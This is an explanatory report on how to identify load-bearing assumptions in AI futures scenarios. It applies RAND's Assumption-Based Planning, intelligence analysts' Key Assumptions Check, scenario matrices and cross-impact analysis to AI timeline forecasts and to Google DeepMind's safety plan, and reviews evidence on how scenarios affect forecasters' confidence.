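# How to find the assumptions that drive AI futures scenarios

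## What a load-bearing assumption is, and how AI scenarios are made

An AI futures scenario describes how artificial intelligence could develop in the coming years and what could follow. Researchers, governments and companies write such scenarios to prepare for events that nobody can predict with confidence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known example, tells a story, with dates, in which AI takes over the work of AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Any scenario rests on assumptions, but only a few of them have much effect on how it ends, and those few are often hard to identify. Military planners, business strategists, climate economists and forecasting researchers have all developed methods for finding them.

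In August 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published dates for the same event: the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI. The three worked with one model and one body of evidence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates:

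| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's are 26 months apart. The three forecasters' early dates nearly agree, but their late dates differ by forty years, so they disagreed far less about how soon an Automated Coder could arrive than about how long it might take if progress is slow. Forecasters also revise their own estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August, his median differed from his own earlier one by roughly as much as it differed from Lifland's.

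We can't tell from the dates alone whether a single assumption is responsible for a gap like this one. Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about one number that matters a lot, or about a dozen that each matter a little. They might also disagree about something the model has no number for.

The three forecasters might also share an assumption that matters more than any they dispute. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given that less than a 4 percent chance. The group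 now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone beyond the Automated Coder, in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives that somewhat less than an even chance. If METR's estimate is right, all three forecasters had underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress, and comparing their August dates would not have revealed the error.

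### The terms that AI forecasters use

The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. This means the model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long, however long the model itself took. Newer models have since reached longer time horizons, and growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time was about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster who extends this trend still has to decide which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and Lifland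 and colleagues doubt that any finite value does.

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. At an uplift of 2, programmers finish in half the time. People inside the same industry report wildly different values. Informal polls at Anthropic reached 12 in October 2026, while Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates about 1.3 from what OpenAI's researchers said they would give up in order to keep the newest AI. (OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with an older model, which probably explains some of the difference.)

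Developers can make a model more capable by spending more computation on its training or by using that computation better. *Effective compute* combines the two by multiplying training computation by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. The AI Futures Project uses effective compute as the scale along which ability rises, though its forecasters say that a single number for this looks "increasingly fraught".

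*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Its length matters as much as its starting date because it determines how long people have to react. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within one year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

### Stories, sets of scenarios and simulations

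A scenario describes a possible course of events, with or without a probability. A forecast states what will happen, when, or how likely it is, so that later events can count for or against it. A model is a set of quantities and the rules that connect them, used to calculate a result from chosen inputs. One publication can be several of these. *AI 2027* is a story, but it draws on trend extrapolations and wargames, and it states that its goal is predictive accuracy.

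They chose the story form because, as Lifland complained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), many people say an AI takeover could happen without working out what it would look like. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. In a story written this way, each episode becomes a premise of the next, and nobody lists the premises. Readers have to find them, which is hard because a good narrative gives a reason for everything that happens in it.

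A story also needs a single date for each event, while a forecast gives a range, so the story's dates may not be its authors' medians. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, roughly what this report calls takeoff, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. *AI 2027* kept the earlier date, which was still his most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median because many later years, each unlikely, can add up to much of the probability. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that changing the date would have been annoying, and suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

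Sets of contrasting scenarios expose some assumptions by varying them. *AI 2027*, for example, has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending that follow from roughly the same premises. A reader who compares them can see the role of the decision whether to slow down, but learns nothing about the story before the split, which both share. Such sets can be useful without agreed probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first settling how likely one is.

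The numbers in a simulation are easy to see. Each forecaster at the AI Futures Project gives a range for every quantity in the model, and readers can change these on the project's website and see a new date. The model's structure, meaning which quantities it includes and what influences what, is much harder to see. Each of the three forecasters also adjusted the model's result by judgement, and those adjustments are assumptions too, though they appear nowhere in the equations.

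### Load-bearing and vulnerable

The term "load-bearing assumption" comes from James Dewar of RAND, an American research organisation that developed a method called Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army. In the chapter *A taxonomy of assumptions* of his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar defines an assumption as "a judgment or evaluation about some characteristic of the future" that underlies a plan. He asks separately which assumptions the plan's success depends on most and which ones events are most likely to overturn. Surprises come mainly from assumptions that meet both descriptions.

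In a RAND report also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) used "important" for the assumptions that Dewar later called load-bearing. Their test is whether the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers.

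Two assumptions in an Army planning document illustrate the first test. The planners assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. That could easily turn out false in some war, but the plan would not change, so by this test the assumption is uncertain but not load-bearing. They also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. If that were false, the plan would be in serious trouble, so this assumption is load-bearing.

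An assumption can matter a great deal and still be almost certain to hold. Every plan relies on the sun rising tomorrow, but planners gain nothing by worrying about it. Dewar gives the example of planning a dinner for two, where a load-bearing assumption is that the other person is free that evening. That assumption is very vulnerable on a first date but pretty solid on a spouse's birthday.

The same sorting works for AI forecasts if "conclusion" replaces "plan". It is quite uncertain which company will lead in 2028, but a wrong guess would probably do little to change the forecast date for the first Automated Coder anywhere. Every AI scenario depends on data centres continuing to receive electricity, but that assumption is safe enough to ignore. The interesting candidates are claims such as "coding uplift will keep growing at its recent rate", which might well be wrong and would make the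 date wrong too.

Applying this idea to forecasts instead of plans brings two complications. First, an assumption about a number can be wrong by different amounts. A doubling time of five months could be off by a week or by a year, and whether it is load-bearing depends on how far off it could plausibly be. Second, an assumption is load-bearing only for a particular conclusion. Suppose an official would start preparing as soon as the chance of an Automated Coder within a year reached 10 percent. In August 2026 that official would have started at once under any of the three forecasts, because even Lifland's 10 percent date was less than a year away. The assumptions on which Lifland and Kokotajlo differed were therefore not load-bearing for that decision.

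### Five kinds of assumption

The easiest assumptions to see are parameter values, the numbers someone feeds into a model. One example is present-day coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August was 2. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join the study. Responses to Anthropic's April staff survey averaged 4. Forecasters had to choose a value even though the evidence ranged from almost no speedup to a fourfold one.

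Structural assumptions concern the form of a model. The simplest version of the August forecast assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially. The exponential form is a structural assumption, while the five-month doubling time is a parameter value. Tadepalli singles out a more contentious case. The AI Futures Project treats the step from an AI that surpasses human AI researchers to one that matches top experts in nearly everything as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect this step to take a long time usually disagree, because they think progress outside AI research depends on data that is slow to collect. Changing the model's parameter values can't capture their objection unless its structure allows for it. Similarly, two forecasters can expect identical test scores and still differ by years because one of them thinks the scores are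 weak evidence of real ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* names this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

Forecasts can differ because of definitions, even when forecasters agree about the world. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but forecasters word the definition differently, and their dates vary as a result. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has some ability, the time until it changes the physical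 world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome.

Scenarios also depend on assumptions about what governments and companies will choose to do. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project did not make clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters assumed they did not. The group then decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who misses that condition will mistake the dates for predictions of what will actually happen.

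Values come in when someone decides what to do. Sarma and colleagues describe a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Better evidence about AI would not resolve their disagreement, and it is useful to know that before they debate doubling times.

Sorting the August disagreement this way narrows the search. All three forecasters used the same definition of the Automated Coder and set deliberate slowdowns aside, and values have no bearing on a date. That leaves the numbers, the structure and the adjustments made by judgement. Kokotajlo moved the model's date only one month earlier. Lifland moved his later, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and partly because training data might run short in ways the model does not represent. Halstead thought the model's 70 percent chance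 of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and cut it to 60 percent.

So at least some of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates comes from something other than the model's numbers. A single assumption explains the gap only if giving Lifland Kokotajlo's view on that point, and changing nothing else, removes most of the 26 months. That may not happen, because assumptions can interact. Two differences that each move the date by a few months can move it by much more together.

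## Choosing the outcome and listing the assumptions

A forecaster must choose a specific outcome before looking for the assumptions that drive it. The outcome should be a date, an event that either happens by a given day or doesn't, or a decision that could go another way. "The future of AI" is too vague. Which assumptions matter most depends on the outcome chosen. For example, the possible shortage of training data that Lifland allowed for probably matters a lot for the date by which an Automated Coder is 90 percent likely, but very little for the chance of one by June 2027.

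The wording of the outcome matters too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, cites forecasts of several different outcomes. A 2020 forecast put the median date for AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution at 2052. Another gave an 8 percent chance that by 2036 programs would do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. In October 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance that by 2029 a computer would pass a test in which it must convince two of three judges that it is human during two-hour interviews.

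Shah and colleagues take the spread of these forecasts as a sign that a wide range of dates is plausible, but the forecasts also rest on different assumptions because they define the outcome differently. For example, the forecast that requires AI to be as cheap as a person depends heavily on the price of computing power, which hardly matters if the outcome is passing a test that ignores cost.

Intelligence analysts have a short exercise for getting the question right. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives examples of questions that contain hidden assumptions. "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" assumes that the weapons exist, and "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" assumes that China will launch them. Questions about AI often have the same fault. "Which company will build superintelligence first?" assumes that some company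 will, and "Once AI automates AI research, will governments have time to react?" assumes that the automation will happen. The primer's remedies include paraphrasing the question, turning it into its opposite, and asking "why?" of each answer until the real problem emerges. With practice, this takes five to ten minutes.

### Assumption-Based Planning

Dewar and a RAND colleague, Morlie Levin, devised Assumption-Based Planning in 1987 for an Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extending current trends into a likely future and planning for that. Dewar and Levin instead started with the assumptions in the Army's existing plans, which they could examine in the present.

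The method has five steps:

1. Identify the assumptions that are important to the plan.
2. Find the ones that could fail within the planning horizon.
3. Define signposts, the observable signs that an assumption is weakening or holding.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar explains the last two steps with the example of an unreliable car. Taking it to the garage before an important evening is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's car is a hedging action. To find what drives a scenario, a forecaster mainly needs the first two steps.

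Steps 1 and 2 apply Dewar's two tests, for importance and for vulnerability. The vulnerability test needs a fixed time horizon, because almost anything could change given unlimited time.

For the Army exercise, Dewar's team worked from a September 1990 draft of the Army's new operational concept. They read the documents, interviewed the drafters, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions. The drafters had stated 15 of these openly and left eight implicit. When Dewar and colleagues looked back at nine of the 23, they judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. One of those was the assumption about long-range weapons. The drafters had not discussed what the Army would do if those weapons proved ineffective.

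The assumptions that planners write down may not be the ones to worry about. The best way to find the others is to look at the actions in the plan. Dewar's team picked out statements of what the Army would do and asked what the world would have to be like for those actions to make sense. "We will stress offensive operations" is a useful statement to examine because an army could stress defence instead. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is a poor one because hardly any army would choose the opposite.

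You can read an AI scenario the same way, with events in place of actions. In *AI 2027*, a company hands its research over to AI. This makes sense only if the company trusts the AI with the work. It greatly speeds up research only if research is limited by a shortage of researchers rather than of computing power for experiments. The story depends on both assumptions, even if they are unstated.

Dewar's 2002 book suggests other ways to find assumptions. Planners can show their list to outsiders under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to point out any that are missing. They can also look for assumptions that the plan itself introduces. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a rival's cheaper factory by building a novel one, and now needs interest rates to stay stable for three years. It also helps to re-examine old plans that have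 worked well, because people forget what made them work.

Another technique is the premortem, in which participants suppose that the whole plan or forecast has turned out wrong and explain how it happened. Their explanations can include causes that nobody would find by going through the existing list of assumptions.

For step 2, Dewar's team wanted experts to suggest events that could happen, and worried that they would instead predict what will happen. The team asked 16 RAND specialists, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each specialist wrote ten yes-or-no questions that would help them work out the Army's new purpose, then revised them after seeing the others' questions. For example, asking whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman pointed to an event that could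 break the assumption that the Army would keep its main role in global stability. Forecasters could try the same thing with AI by writing the ten questions they would ask on waking in 2032. Dewar's team had no systematic procedure for matching questions to assumptions and relied on judgement.

Nobody has shown that the method makes plans succeed more often. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method, and that the practical test was whether planners found it useful. The cases in the 2002 book are instructive but anecdotal. In late 2000 Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had got very far with this. A vulnerable assumption can also hold. In 1987 the team had warned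 that the Army was counting on America's lead in long-range weapons, but that lead became more secure in the following years.

### The Key Assumptions Check

Intelligence analysts apply a similar method to judgements instead of plans. In a Key Assumptions Check, they list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide to the technique, they then ask how confident they are in each assumption, what could undermine it, whether it might have been true in the past but be less so now, and whether the conclusion would change much if it were wrong.

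The guide's example is the 2002 sniper attacks in the Washington area. Investigators assumed the sniper was a lone white man with military training, driving a white van. Checking the assumptions would have meant rating each part of that description separately. It was highly likely that the sniper was male, but most of the other parts were much less certain. The killers were a man and a teenager, both Black, in a blue car.

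*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA assessment built around such a check. The assessment's writers found four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgement. For each one, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in that evidence and the consequences if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that it was no longer correct. An appendix rated their confidence in each assumption and how critical it was to the conclusion. This is a good template for checking an AI forecast.

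Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 papers: 29 from the CIA, 14 from the National Intelligence Council and a mixed set of 20. Only 18 visibly used any structured technique, and just one of the CIA papers rested on an assumptions check. The reviewers judged that the papers using structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. This is weak evidence that the techniques widened the range, because the sample was small, the papers dealt with different subjects, and analysts already inclined to consider alternatives may have been the ones who chose the techniques. The reviewers also did not check which papers proved right.

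Experiments that measured performance gave mixed results. A 2000 study from the Joint Military Intelligence College found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one trial but had little effect in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list all the plausible explanations and look for evidence against each. The method reduced confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only in people who had never worked in intelligence.

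In two experiments that Philip Tetlock described in 2005, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to prepare people for several futures, not to predict one. None of these experiments tested the Key Assumptions Check. A forecaster has good reason to expect that listing assumptions will make an argument easier to inspect, but not yet that it will make the forecast more accurate.

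### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Unlike most people who write AI scenarios, Shah and colleagues listed their assumptions, explained what each one implied, and in places described what would happen if it failed. In their plan, developers train AI systems under close oversight, with other AI systems helping to judge the answers. Developers then monitor the systems in use, restrict what those systems can access, and keep dangerous abilities away from malicious users. The methods are meant to fit into the way companies already train models, so that a company could adopt them at short notice.

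The plan addresses AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A suitable yes-or-no outcome is therefore whether the plan would prevent severe harm if such AI arrived by 2030. The assumptions below are sorted for that outcome.

| Assumption | If it were false | Load | Vulnerability before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: learning and search, with ever more computation and data | If progress stalled, the dangers would shrink too. If a different paradigm took over, much of the plan would no longer fit. | Heavy | Low |
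| There is no ceiling at human ability | People could oversee AI with less help from AI | Light | Very low |
| Timelines are uncertain, and may be short | DeepMind could give more effort to slow, fundamental research | Light | Almost none, as worded |
| AI may speed up AI research in a feedback loop | Safety researchers would have more time | Light | Low |
| Progress is approximately continuous, without large jumps | Dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had tested defences against them | Heavy | Moderate |

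Three of the five assumptions are light because they are cautious. If AI never passed human ability, or took until 2060, DeepMind would have over-prepared, but its defences would still work. The sorting changes with the outcome. If the question were instead which research DeepMind should fund now, the assumption about timelines would be heavy, because the possibility of AGI by 2030 is the main reason to favour methods that a company can apply immediately.

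The continuity assumption deserves the most attention. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability won't leap ahead while computation, data and research effort grow gradually. They rely on this to test defences step by step and to postpone work on dangers that are not yet in sight. They have decent evidence for it, because large jumps are rare in the history of technology and researchers have predicted scores on broad AI tests to within about 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in training computation. But the plan could still miss a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues note that somebody outside the company might find a trick that makes a model already in public use much more capable, which would give many people new abilities that had never been safety tested.

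The continuity assumption also doesn't limit how fast AI advances in calendar time. If AI sped up research tenfold, progress could be smooth relative to research effort and still give people weeks where they had expected months. The plan therefore needs safety research to speed up along with everything else. Shah and colleagues expect safety research and AI progress to accelerate at roughly similar rates in the foreseeable future, and say the longer term is hard to predict. This expectation is not one of the five assumptions, but the plan depends on it at least as much as on continuity, and it looks more likely to fail.

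Like the Army's list, the paper's official list leaves out some of the most important assumptions. Two other candidates appear elsewhere in the paper. The first is that dangerous abilities will arise in the leading models of a few central developers. If they came instead from combinations of parts that anyone could rebuild, blocking access to one company's model would achieve little. The second is that rival companies will take similar precautions. If they don't, a malicious user can switch to a less secure system. Shah and colleagues discuss both but treat the second as a matter for governance, outside the plan's technical scope. The second is probably the most vulnerable assumption of all, because it depends on competitors' choices.

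### How lists go wrong

A list of assumptions can be too long to use. Dewar and colleagues declined to set a limit but thought that 2,000 was "clearly too many". They advise raising the standard for importance if necessary, but waiting until after step 2, when many items drop out anyway. They had reason to be careful about cutting, because the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe had once looked unlikely enough to leave out. *Assumption Surfacing*, a guide from a university handbook, suggests a quicker filter: writing the opposite of each assumption next to it and dropping the pair if it makes little difference which is true. Ranking the remaining assumptions is a separate task, which scenario planners usually do in workshops.

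Some assumptions are so cautious that no event could break them, which makes a list of them look safe. Artner and colleagues found an intelligence paper whose key judgement was a tautology. DeepMind's assumption about timelines has a milder form of the problem, since it is consistent with AGI arriving in either 2027 or 2060. Analysts can fix this by asking what must be true for the plan to work. DeepMind's plan works only if the company can put its defences in place quickly, whenever AGI arrives. The company could test that with a drill, which it might fail.

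Lists of assumptions can also include conclusions. One of the Army's 23 assumptions was that it would prefer "nonlinear" operations, those without a continuous front, because they suited its strengths. The planners had decided this based on their beliefs about the world, but Dewar's team was mainly interested in things the Army could not control. A forecaster can spot conclusions by asking why anyone believes each item. If the answer is another item on the list, the two are not independent. For example, DeepMind's continuity assumption partly depends on the current paradigm continuing, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so a change of paradigm could make both assumptions false.

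"Takeoff will be fast" is the most common example of a forecast used as a premise in arguments about AI. People use it to argue that governments will have little time to react. The forecast depends on claims about how much AI speeds up research, how far computing power limits experiments, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Those claims belong on the list of assumptions.

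## Ranking assumptions by judgement in scenario planning

Scenario planners usually rank assumptions by scoring them in a workshop. They work with "driving forces", the trends and pressures that shape an organisation's future and lie largely outside its control, such as energy prices or government policy. Most assumptions in an AI forecast are easy to restate as driving forces. For example, "Coding uplift will keep growing at its recent rate" becomes "growth of coding uplift", which the planners then score for importance and uncertainty.

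American and French government agencies began using scenarios in the 1950s for policies whose effects would last decades. The oil company Shell adopted them in the late 1960s, and other companies took notice when it responded successfully to the 1973 jump in oil prices. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) says that by 1981, 38 percent of the companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of America's largest firms, reported using the method. Researchers still don't agree on what a scenario is, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) cites several who think the lack of a clear definition is holding the field back.

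### The two-axis matrix

Planners call their standard procedure "intuitive logics", because participants rely on their own reasoning about causes instead of a formal model. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe its eight stages:

1. Choose the issue.
2. List the driving forces that could affect it.
3. Group the forces into clusters and draw arrows from causes to effects, so that each cluster leads to one outcome. In an exercise about Covid, one cluster led to the number of deaths.
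4. For each cluster, name the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible.
5. Rank the clusters by how uncertain their outcomes are and how much they would affect the issue, and pick the top two.
6. Cross those two to make a grid with four quadrants.
7. Note the main features of each quadrant.
8. Write a story for each quadrant that explains how it came about.

Suppose a group wants to know whether an Automated Coder will exist by the end of 2029, allowing for deliberate slowdowns. Its members might score five driving forces out of 5 (the numbers here are invented):

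| Driving force | Impact | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of coding uplift | 5 | 5 |
| Government limits on AI development | 4 | 5 |
| Growth of computing power for AI research | 5 | 3 |
| Electricity for existing data centres | 5 | 1 |
| Which company leads | 1 | 5 |

Uplift and government limits rank highest, so they become the axes. The group then writes four stories, one for each combination of whether uplift keeps rising or levels off and whether governments impose limits. Electricity and the leading company drop out, as they did under Dewar's two tests. A high impact score means an assumption is load-bearing, and a high uncertainty score means, roughly, that it is vulnerable. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a joint project of RAND and Metaculus, compares this ranking to value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the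 answer to one question to change a forecast on another.

The impact score is the least reliable part of the procedure. Participants have to judge how strongly a force would affect the outcome, which is what the exercise is meant to find out, and they usually do so before anyone has worked out how the force would change the date. They also score each force separately, so the scores don't reflect interactions, such as rising uplift speeding up progress only when computing power also grows.

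Averaging the scores can hide the disagreements that are most useful to know about. Suppose half the group thinks computing power barely affects the date and scores it 1, while the other half scores it 5. The average is 3, so computing power drops off the shortlist, even though the group disagrees about it more than any other force. To explain why two forecasters differ, it helps to keep the individual scores and look at their spread.

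The limit of two axes is for convenience, since each extra axis doubles the number of stories and five axes would need 32. The forces left out still matter. In the example, all four stories might be based on the same assumption about growth in computing power without anyone noticing, just as the two endings of *AI 2027* share everything before the split.

Critics also fault the stories that planners produce. According to FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide to the matrix, the method tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present, probably because the easiest way to find two ends for an axis is to stretch a current trend in both directions. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method*, argue that planners focus too much on "efficient" causes, Aristotle's term for whatever directly brings something about. A diagram of events causing other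 events could easily leave out that some AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and would probably look for another route if one were blocked.

### Grids of factors and states

Morphological analysis lets planners consider more than two factors at once. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s to search for new inventions. Planners list the factors, write down the possible states of each, and treat every combination of states as a candidate scenario. Then they discard the combinations that contain two states that can't occur together. Five factors with three states each give 243 combinations, and each impossible pair rules out 27 of them, though these sets can overlap.

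A small grid for the Automated Coder could have three factors:

| Factor | One state | The other state |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI research | Grows fast | Grows slowly |
| Coding uplift | Keeps rising | Levels off |
| Government policy | No limits | Limits |

This gives eight combinations. Some look odd, but none is impossible, so morphological analysis keeps all eight. To narrow them down, planners need to judge how strongly each state encourages or discourages the others.

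Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, adds those judgements. Participants usually score each influence from −3 to +3. Every factor here has only two states, so each influence needs only one number. In the table below, a positive number means a push towards the state named at the top of the column, and a negative number means a push towards its opposite. These scores are invented too.

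| If this is the case | Computing grows fast | Uplift keeps rising | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing grows fast | | +2 | 0 |
| Computing grows slowly | | −2 | 0 |
| Uplift keeps rising | +2 | | −2 |
| Uplift levels off | −2 | | +1 |
| No limits | +1 | +1 | |
| Limits | −1 | −1 | |

In one combination, computing grows fast, uplift keeps rising and governments impose no limits. Computing gets +2 from rising uplift and +1 from the absence of limits, and the total of +3 fits fast growth. Uplift also gets +3, which fits its continued rise. But policy gets 0 from computing and −2 from rising uplift. The total of −2 points towards limits, so the combination is inconsistent by the group's own scores.

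Only two of the eight combinations pass this check for all three factors. In one, computing grows fast, uplift keeps rising and governments impose limits. In the other, computing grows slowly, uplift levels off and governments impose none. By these scores, two of the four stories in the earlier two-axis matrix are internally inconsistent.

A group could find which judgements its results depend on by changing one score at a time and checking which combinations then pass. Suppose the group decides that rising uplift makes governments afraid of falling behind other countries, and changes that −2 to +1. The combination of fast computing, rising uplift and limits now fails, and the one with no limits passes. Suppose instead that the −2 stays, but limits slow computing much more strongly, at −3 instead of −1. Then no combination with rising uplift passes, because rising uplift leads to limits,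 which slow computing too much for uplift to keep rising. The results in this grid therefore depend on how governments respond to rising uplift and how strongly limits slow computing.

The consistency check only finds combinations of assumptions that could last. An inconsistent combination can still occur for a while, and with AI that may be long enough to matter. Governments might take two years to respond to rising uplift, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was 15 months away. A group that discarded the scenario with no limits would have lost the one most likely to hold until governments responded.

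Climate researchers have tried the method on scenarios that people had used. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published emissions scenarios built around four storylines. The storylines differed in whether the world put economic growth or the environment first, and in whether it became more global or more regional. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, worried that choosing a few storylines by hand could leave out important developments, and that nobody had documented whether the assumptions within each storyline fitted together. They used cross-impact balance analysis to score the storylines, build a very large number of alternative combinations and rank these by consistency.

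The four storylines varied widely in consistency, and the IPCC's set had too few scenarios in which the world develops in a highly carbon-intensive way. The second result is more worrying, because people who took the four storylines as the full range would have paid too little attention to a consistent type of future. The result depends on the judgements behind the scores, and other experts might have scored the influences differently. It also doesn't show which future was most likely.

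### What happens to people's confidence

Most experiments on scenario planning have measured its effect on the people who do it, and the first few contradicted each other. In two experiments that Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, giving ranges that they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, so they had become less confident. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for fifty-year forecasts of things like the murder rate in Chicago and the population of the world. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none.

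Phadnis and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. Schoemaker had no control group, and the MBA students knew more about their subject than the undergraduates did about theirs. Wider ranges help people who are overconfident, as most people are. But neither experiment could show whether the change was an improvement, because that requires comparing the ranges with what happened later.

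Schoemaker thought scenarios worked by using one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counter another, overconfidence in a single forecast. People often judge a detailed combination of events to be likelier than one of its parts, so a detailed story can make a neglected possibility feel real enough to weaken their confidence in the forecast. The main criticism of scenarios is that the same bias makes a vivid story seem likelier, when each added detail should make it seem less likely. A story with ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, has about an 11 percent chance overall.

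Philip Tetlock also found this effect in experts in his 2005 experiments, in which scenarios made predictions less accurate. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he had specialists imagine different ways Canada might break up or hold together, and different futures for Japan's economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100 percent, as they should when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. Afterwards, they thought every outcome was likelier. The average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent, according to a 2006 article on the economics website Econlib.

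LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that the total rose further when the scenarios were more detailed. The effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, were more likely to dismiss the strange stories. Foxes also seemed to lose the most accuracy, though the evidence on this was limited.

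A forecaster can correct the total by dividing each probability by the sum, so an outcome given 40 percent in a set that adds up to 158 becomes 25 percent. This doesn't change the order of the outcomes, which the exercise may also have distorted. When Tetlock pointed out the error, the hedgehogs tended to go back to their earlier forecasts, while the foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise. A safer habit is to write down probabilities before reading any stories and to justify every later change.

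Planners reply that scenarios exist to prepare people. *The current state of scenario development (2007)*, a catalogue of scenario techniques, places this principle at the centre of the field. On this view, it does not matter that a vivid story seems more likely than it is, because nobody is supposed to assign it a probability.

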